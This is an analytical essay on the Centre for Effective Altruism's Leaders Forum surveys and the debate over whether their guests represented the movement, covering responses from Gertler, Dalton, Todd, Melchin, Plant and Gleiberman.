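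AI safety specialists had different priorities. Before the 2023 forum, Justen, Base and Li of CEA sent a questionnaire to 54 specialists and received 19 replies. Respondents most wanted more information security experts in the field, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising doctoral students in machine learning. The AI governance and technical research groups both ranked information security first or joint first. Justen and colleagues cautioned that these were the views of experts whom experienced CEA staff already knew.

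The forum's attendees answered a question about recruiting for effective altruism, while the AI specialists answered one about a single field. The 2024 attendees also strongly agreed that AI safety should include many more people who are not into effective altruism, so they may have expected much of the field's technical talent to come from outside the movement.

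## Who speaks for the movement: the dispute over the survey

Gertler's write-up drew 51 comments on the EA Forum, and much of the argument was about whom CEA had invited and how much weight their answers deserved. One reader found it ironic that the leaders called for a more welcoming and open-minded movement when CEA had surveyed such a narrow group, and suspected that a more varied group would have made that call more strongly.

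### The missing organisations

By that reader's count, about half of the respondents were in London and about 30% in the San Francisco Bay Area, mostly at organisations focused on extinction risks or the long-run future. (The London figure seems to include Oxford and Cambridge, where at least seven of the 33 worked.) Groups that prioritised global poverty were largely absent, and animal groups were too, to a lesser extent. The reader named seven organisations that most members would have expected to see, among them GiveWell, Rethink Priorities and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities. In the survey, leaders had allocated about 30% of the movement's resources to AI, and the reader thought this figure would mean something radically different if CEA had disproportionately left out people who favoured other causes.

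Gertler answered that some of the seven had people who were invited but didn't come or didn't fill in the questionnaire. A commenter called Peter said this was highly misleading at best. Gertler checked the invitation emails and reported that three of the seven had people invited, and Peter apologised. The other four probably included Rethink Priorities and LEAN, a network for local groups, because someone from their parent organisation, Rethink Charity, wrote that neither had been invited, although both had been in earlier years.

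Another reader thought privacy was a poor reason for CEA to withhold the list of invited organisations, because nearly all of them worked openly within the movement and few outsiders read the EA Forum. The reader asked whether privacy was the true reason, and argued that CEA should either keep such a meeting secret or disclose it fully. Gertler said it was the true reason, but conceded that CEA had ended up in an awkward middle ground. CEA had generally published nothing from earlier forums.

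An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who had not attended the forum defended the compromise, arguing that CEA might well publish nothing if it had to choose between everything and nothing, and that organisations could reasonably want different degrees of public association with the movement. This is a fair defence of withholding names, but it doesn't explain why CEA published so little else about the guest list. Gertler's answer about the seven organisations had already shown that CEA could give a count without naming them.

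### What the missing answers could change

Suppose the 33 respondents had averaged 30% for AI and the 23 people who didn't answer would have averaged 10%. The mean for all 56 would be (33 × 30 + 23 × 10) ÷ 56, or about 22%, so the published figure would overstate the invitees' support for AI by about eight percentage points.

AI's first place is harder to overturn. Respondents gave global health 10.9% on average, and in the same example, the missing 23 would have had to give it about 37% to bring it level with AI.

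A perfect response rate would have answered only part of the objection, because CEA had chosen the 56 people itself. Someone had made the same complaint two years earlier, when 80,000 Hours announced the results of its 2017 survey on the EA Forum and one of the people who had taken it doubted how well it represented the movement's leaders. Jacy Reese had said of that survey that writers should put qualifications up front, because even thoughtful readers would not work them all out for themselves. The critic of the 2019 guest list quoted this advice to Gertler, whose warnings did not cover how CEA had picked its guests.

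### What Dalton conceded

Max Dalton, by then CEA's permanent executive director, went further than Gertler, writing that CEA had a history of "pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways" and that readers were right to be suspicious of how it handled causes. His example was the *Effective Altruism Handbook*, which he had published in 2018 without consulting enough researchers who weren't longtermists. CEA now lists that edition among its mistakes. The edition covered risks from AI at much greater length than any other cause and included little about why many members put global health or animals first, yet CEA presented it as the thinking of the whole movement.

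The handbook was one of several such lapses on the same list. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main introductory website covered several longtermist causes but left out global poverty, which was the most popular cause in the EA Survey at the time. CEA's large conferences in 2015 and 2016 had no strong material on animals, because the organisers didn't work in that field and hadn't sought enough advice from people who did.

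Dalton regretted the forum's name and also took some of the blame for the survey post, which several people at CEA had read before publication. The post included a warning not to treat the results as the movement's view, but he thought the title suggested that leaders had settled the priorities and that others should probably adopt them. He proposed describing the guests more humbly as "some people who CEA staff think it would be useful to get together". He wrote that readers could still learn something from such a group but should change their minds less because of it.

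Dalton's critic thanked him and welcomed his candour. But Dalton's concessions were about CEA's conduct. They did not settle whether the leaders' views were unusual, whether it would matter if they were, or whether the forum had much effect on the movement.

### Comparing leaders with members

Todd took up the comparison in May 2020, in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*. Critics of the leaders' surveys usually appealed to the EA Survey, which had roughly 2,500 respondents. Todd objected that anyone could take it, so it was unclear why its overall results should set the movement's priorities. Respondents to the 2019 edition rated their own engagement from 1 to 5, which let him separate them by how involved they were. A 5 meant heavy involvement, such as helping to lead a local group or working at an organisation in the movement. A 4 meant extensive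 contact, such as attending a major conference or applying for career advice.

About 450 of the 2,100 people who answered that question chose 5. Todd guessed that only 40% of engaged members had taken the survey, so he estimated that around 1,000 people were at that level.

| Group | Longtermist | Near-term | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders: ideal share of resources | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Members at level 5: top cause | 48% | 24% | 28% |
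| Members at levels 4 and 5: top cause | 43% | 33% | about 24% |

Members at level 3 differed much more. Their most popular causes were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%). Todd concluded that the divide was between the movement's most engaged 1,000 to 2,000 people, including the leaders, and everyone else.

He recognised that his evidence might be circular, because if people who weren't longtermists found it hard to get a job in the movement, a group defined partly by having such jobs would lean towards longtermism. He therefore also looked at EA Forum users, a group Joey Savoie had suggested in an article calling for more representativeness. Their priorities were close to the leaders' too.

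A bigger difficulty is that leaders divided up a portfolio, while members named the cause they thought most important. A leader who would give 55% to longtermist work, 25% to near-term work and 20% to meta work would probably have named a longtermist cause on the members' question. If all the leaders had held this view, they would have looked 55% longtermist on their own question and 100% longtermist on the members' question, where the figure for the most engaged members was 48%. Todd pointed out the mismatch himself but found it notable that the figures lined up. The figures are compatible with close agreement, but also with leaders being far more longtermist than even the most engaged members.

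Climate change is another weak point, because CEA didn't offer it to leaders as a separate option. A reader asked Todd why it was missing, saying it had ranked second among all causes in the 2019 EA Survey. Todd had merged it into his broader categories.

### People who changed their minds and people who left

Denise Melchin, replying to Todd, doubted that the engagement ratings should be taken at face value. She argued that because longtermism had become dominant, people who didn't share it might now feel less involved and say so, even if they gave as much money as before and had the same career plans. Others might have stopped identifying with the movement altogether. Michael Plant shared her worry, writing that leaders and engaged members could have come to agree either because members were persuaded or because those who disagreed had left. His impression was that more had left than had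 been persuaded, and he thought that if agreement was valuable, this was a bad way to reach it.

David Moss, who had prepared the data for Todd, had comparable figures going back to 2017. Over that period, longtermist causes gained support among EA Survey respondents as a whole and global poverty lost some, though poverty still had over 50% more support than AI. The views of EA Forum members, about a fifth of the sample, had been more stable and closer to the leaders' throughout. Moss also had evidence that many individuals had switched to longtermist causes, especially AI.

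So some people did seem to have been persuaded. Moss did not think this ruled out departures, which might have happened before 2017. A survey of current members is a poor way to detect departures, since most people who leave stop answering. Jonas Vollmer said he knew many more people who had become longtermists than people who had left over longtermism, but people inside a movement are likely to lose touch with those who leave.

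Melchin added that some people who seemed to have converted to longtermism might not have. Melchin might have appeared to move towards it, but had remained fairly agnostic and put the community's preferences first. Some people might also have felt they had to appear longtermist to keep their access to the community. Michelle Hutchinson, by contrast, said she had cared about the long-run future since about 2009 but for years hadn't known how to act on it, so her views seemed to change later than they did.

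Todd accepted that departures might be a factor, but he argued that this would be a different problem from the one critics described. The unusual priorities of the most engaged 2,000 members would be putting people off, but the leaders would still be in step with those members. In January 2022 he still thought the post had made an important point.

### Whether leaders ought to match members

Plant pressed Todd on why the match mattered. He thought that if leaders should represent the community but had instead changed it until it resembled them, that was a reason for remorse. He also argued that CEA could have solved the problem more simply by inviting a more representative group. Todd said he wasn't taking a position on how important representativeness was. He wanted people to think about how to run a movement whose newcomers have mainstream priorities and whose core members have some unusual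 ones.

He still thought it reasonable to design shared infrastructure, such as the main conferences, around the priorities of the core 2,000. One reader, Grayden, objected that this way of counting left out people who earned money and donated it, though the movement needed them as much as it needed the people doing the work.

In his 2019 comments, Dalton instead suggested paying an independent contractor to find and survey experts, meaning people who had spent more than two years working full-time on which causes matter most. In 2022 he said he had tried a couple of times to commission something similar, without success. He guessed that such experts would lean 70–80% towards longtermist work or reducing extinction risks, and CEA was aiming for about that balance in its own content.

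Linch, a strongly longtermist commenter, thought an expert survey would have a selection problem of its own. People who spend years comparing causes tend to be those who find the answer far from obvious and are drawn to esoteric answers. Someone who heard of effective altruism in 2013 and promptly began earning money to give to the global poor would be less likely to appear in the sample. He compared such a survey to polling philosophers of religion about God. They are more likely than other philosophers to believe, but he wouldn't change his mind because of that. Another commenter said that if an institute hired only people with a certain outlook, a hundred more of them would add no more evidence than extra copies of the same newspaper.

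Dalton agreed that the method would be "a minefield" but preferred it to his staff's best guess. His proposal would have made the basis of CEA's choices easier to inspect, but the choices couldn't have been neutral, because someone would still have had to decide who counted as an expert.

### A critic from outside

Todd saw newcomers with common-sense priorities, but Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp who had followed the movement's online discussions for four years, saw the result of a deliberate strategy. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023), Gleiberman argues that the movement presented itself to the public as a campaign against global poverty, while its core had cared about AI and extinction risks from the start. In this account, vague phrases such as "doing good" could cover both and helped lead recruits from one to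 the other.

In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, recommended that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours talk publicly about lives saved and let committed members hear about extinction risks. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, agreed with the core's priorities but was uneasy that they differed so much from the introductory material. In 2018 he wrote that the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". Todd's post also partly supports this account. He warned that leading with global health and climate change could feel like a "bait and switch" when people discovered the real priorities, and gave this as one reason 80,000 Hours had moved away from that approach.

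Gleiberman lists the Leaders Forum among the ways CEA steers the movement, along with the conferences, the handbook, the EA Forum and grants to local groups. The list cites Gertler's 2019 write-up as evidence that CEA runs the event, but doesn't use the survey's figures. On this view, the critics in the 2019 thread wrongly assumed that the movement's direction was open to debate, when a small group had founded it to pursue a particular vision. Many who resisted the growing focus on AI seemed to have drifted away since 2018, as Melchin and Plant feared.

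The survey figures are evidence against the more sweeping version of this account. Leaders had little reason to flatter the public in a questionnaire for CEA, yet they wanted nearly a quarter of resources to go to near-term work. Todd estimated that global health was also getting more of the movement's money than any other cause. *EA is more than longtermism*, an EA Forum post that did not refer to the paper, likewise concluded that the movement could not be reduced to longtermism.

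Gleiberman's method also limits what the paper can establish. The paper draws on 4,836 documents selected from a collection of more than 12,000. Gleiberman did not interview members, expecting interviews to be less candid than the online discussions. The documents can show that some influential people favoured keeping AI in the background, but not how many agreed with them. Others in the movement openly objected. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty had drawn many people in, had by contrast warned that making extinction risk the movement's public face threatened its breadth, as Rethink Priorities noted when it presented the 2019 EA Survey's results on causes.

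### Influence, and what CEA changed

The forum's guest list mattered much more if the meeting shaped decisions than if it was only a place to talk. In CEA's survey of invitees to the 2023 forum, respondents rated how far their organisations deferred to others on priorities, from 1 (no deference) to 7 (total deference). The average was 4.4 for Open Philanthropy and 2.1 for CEA, which suggests that the movement's largest funder had more influence over these organisations than the forum's host did. The meeting may still have mattered, since Open Philanthropy's staff had been the largest group of respondents in 2019. Respondents in 2023 also tended to agree that the movement had a leadership vacuum that someone needed to fill, though some found the statement ambiguous.

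CEA presented the 2023 results quite differently from those of 2019. It named 31 of the 45 people it had asked to take the survey, including Labenz, Wise and Dalton, who had voted on the 2019 guest list, and Kulveit, the critic of the movement's public messaging. Near the top of the write-up, it said that the results showed the average views of people who had accepted an invitation, not the views of the movement or its leaders. It added that the guests were not a decision-making body and still had many disagreements when they left. Dalton had offered much the same description in the comments four years earlier.

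In 2024 Rethink Priorities tried to survey people who hadn't been invited to the forum by sending a shorter questionnaire about skills and hiring to other organisations in the movement. Only seven people answered, so it based its report mainly on the attendees' answers.
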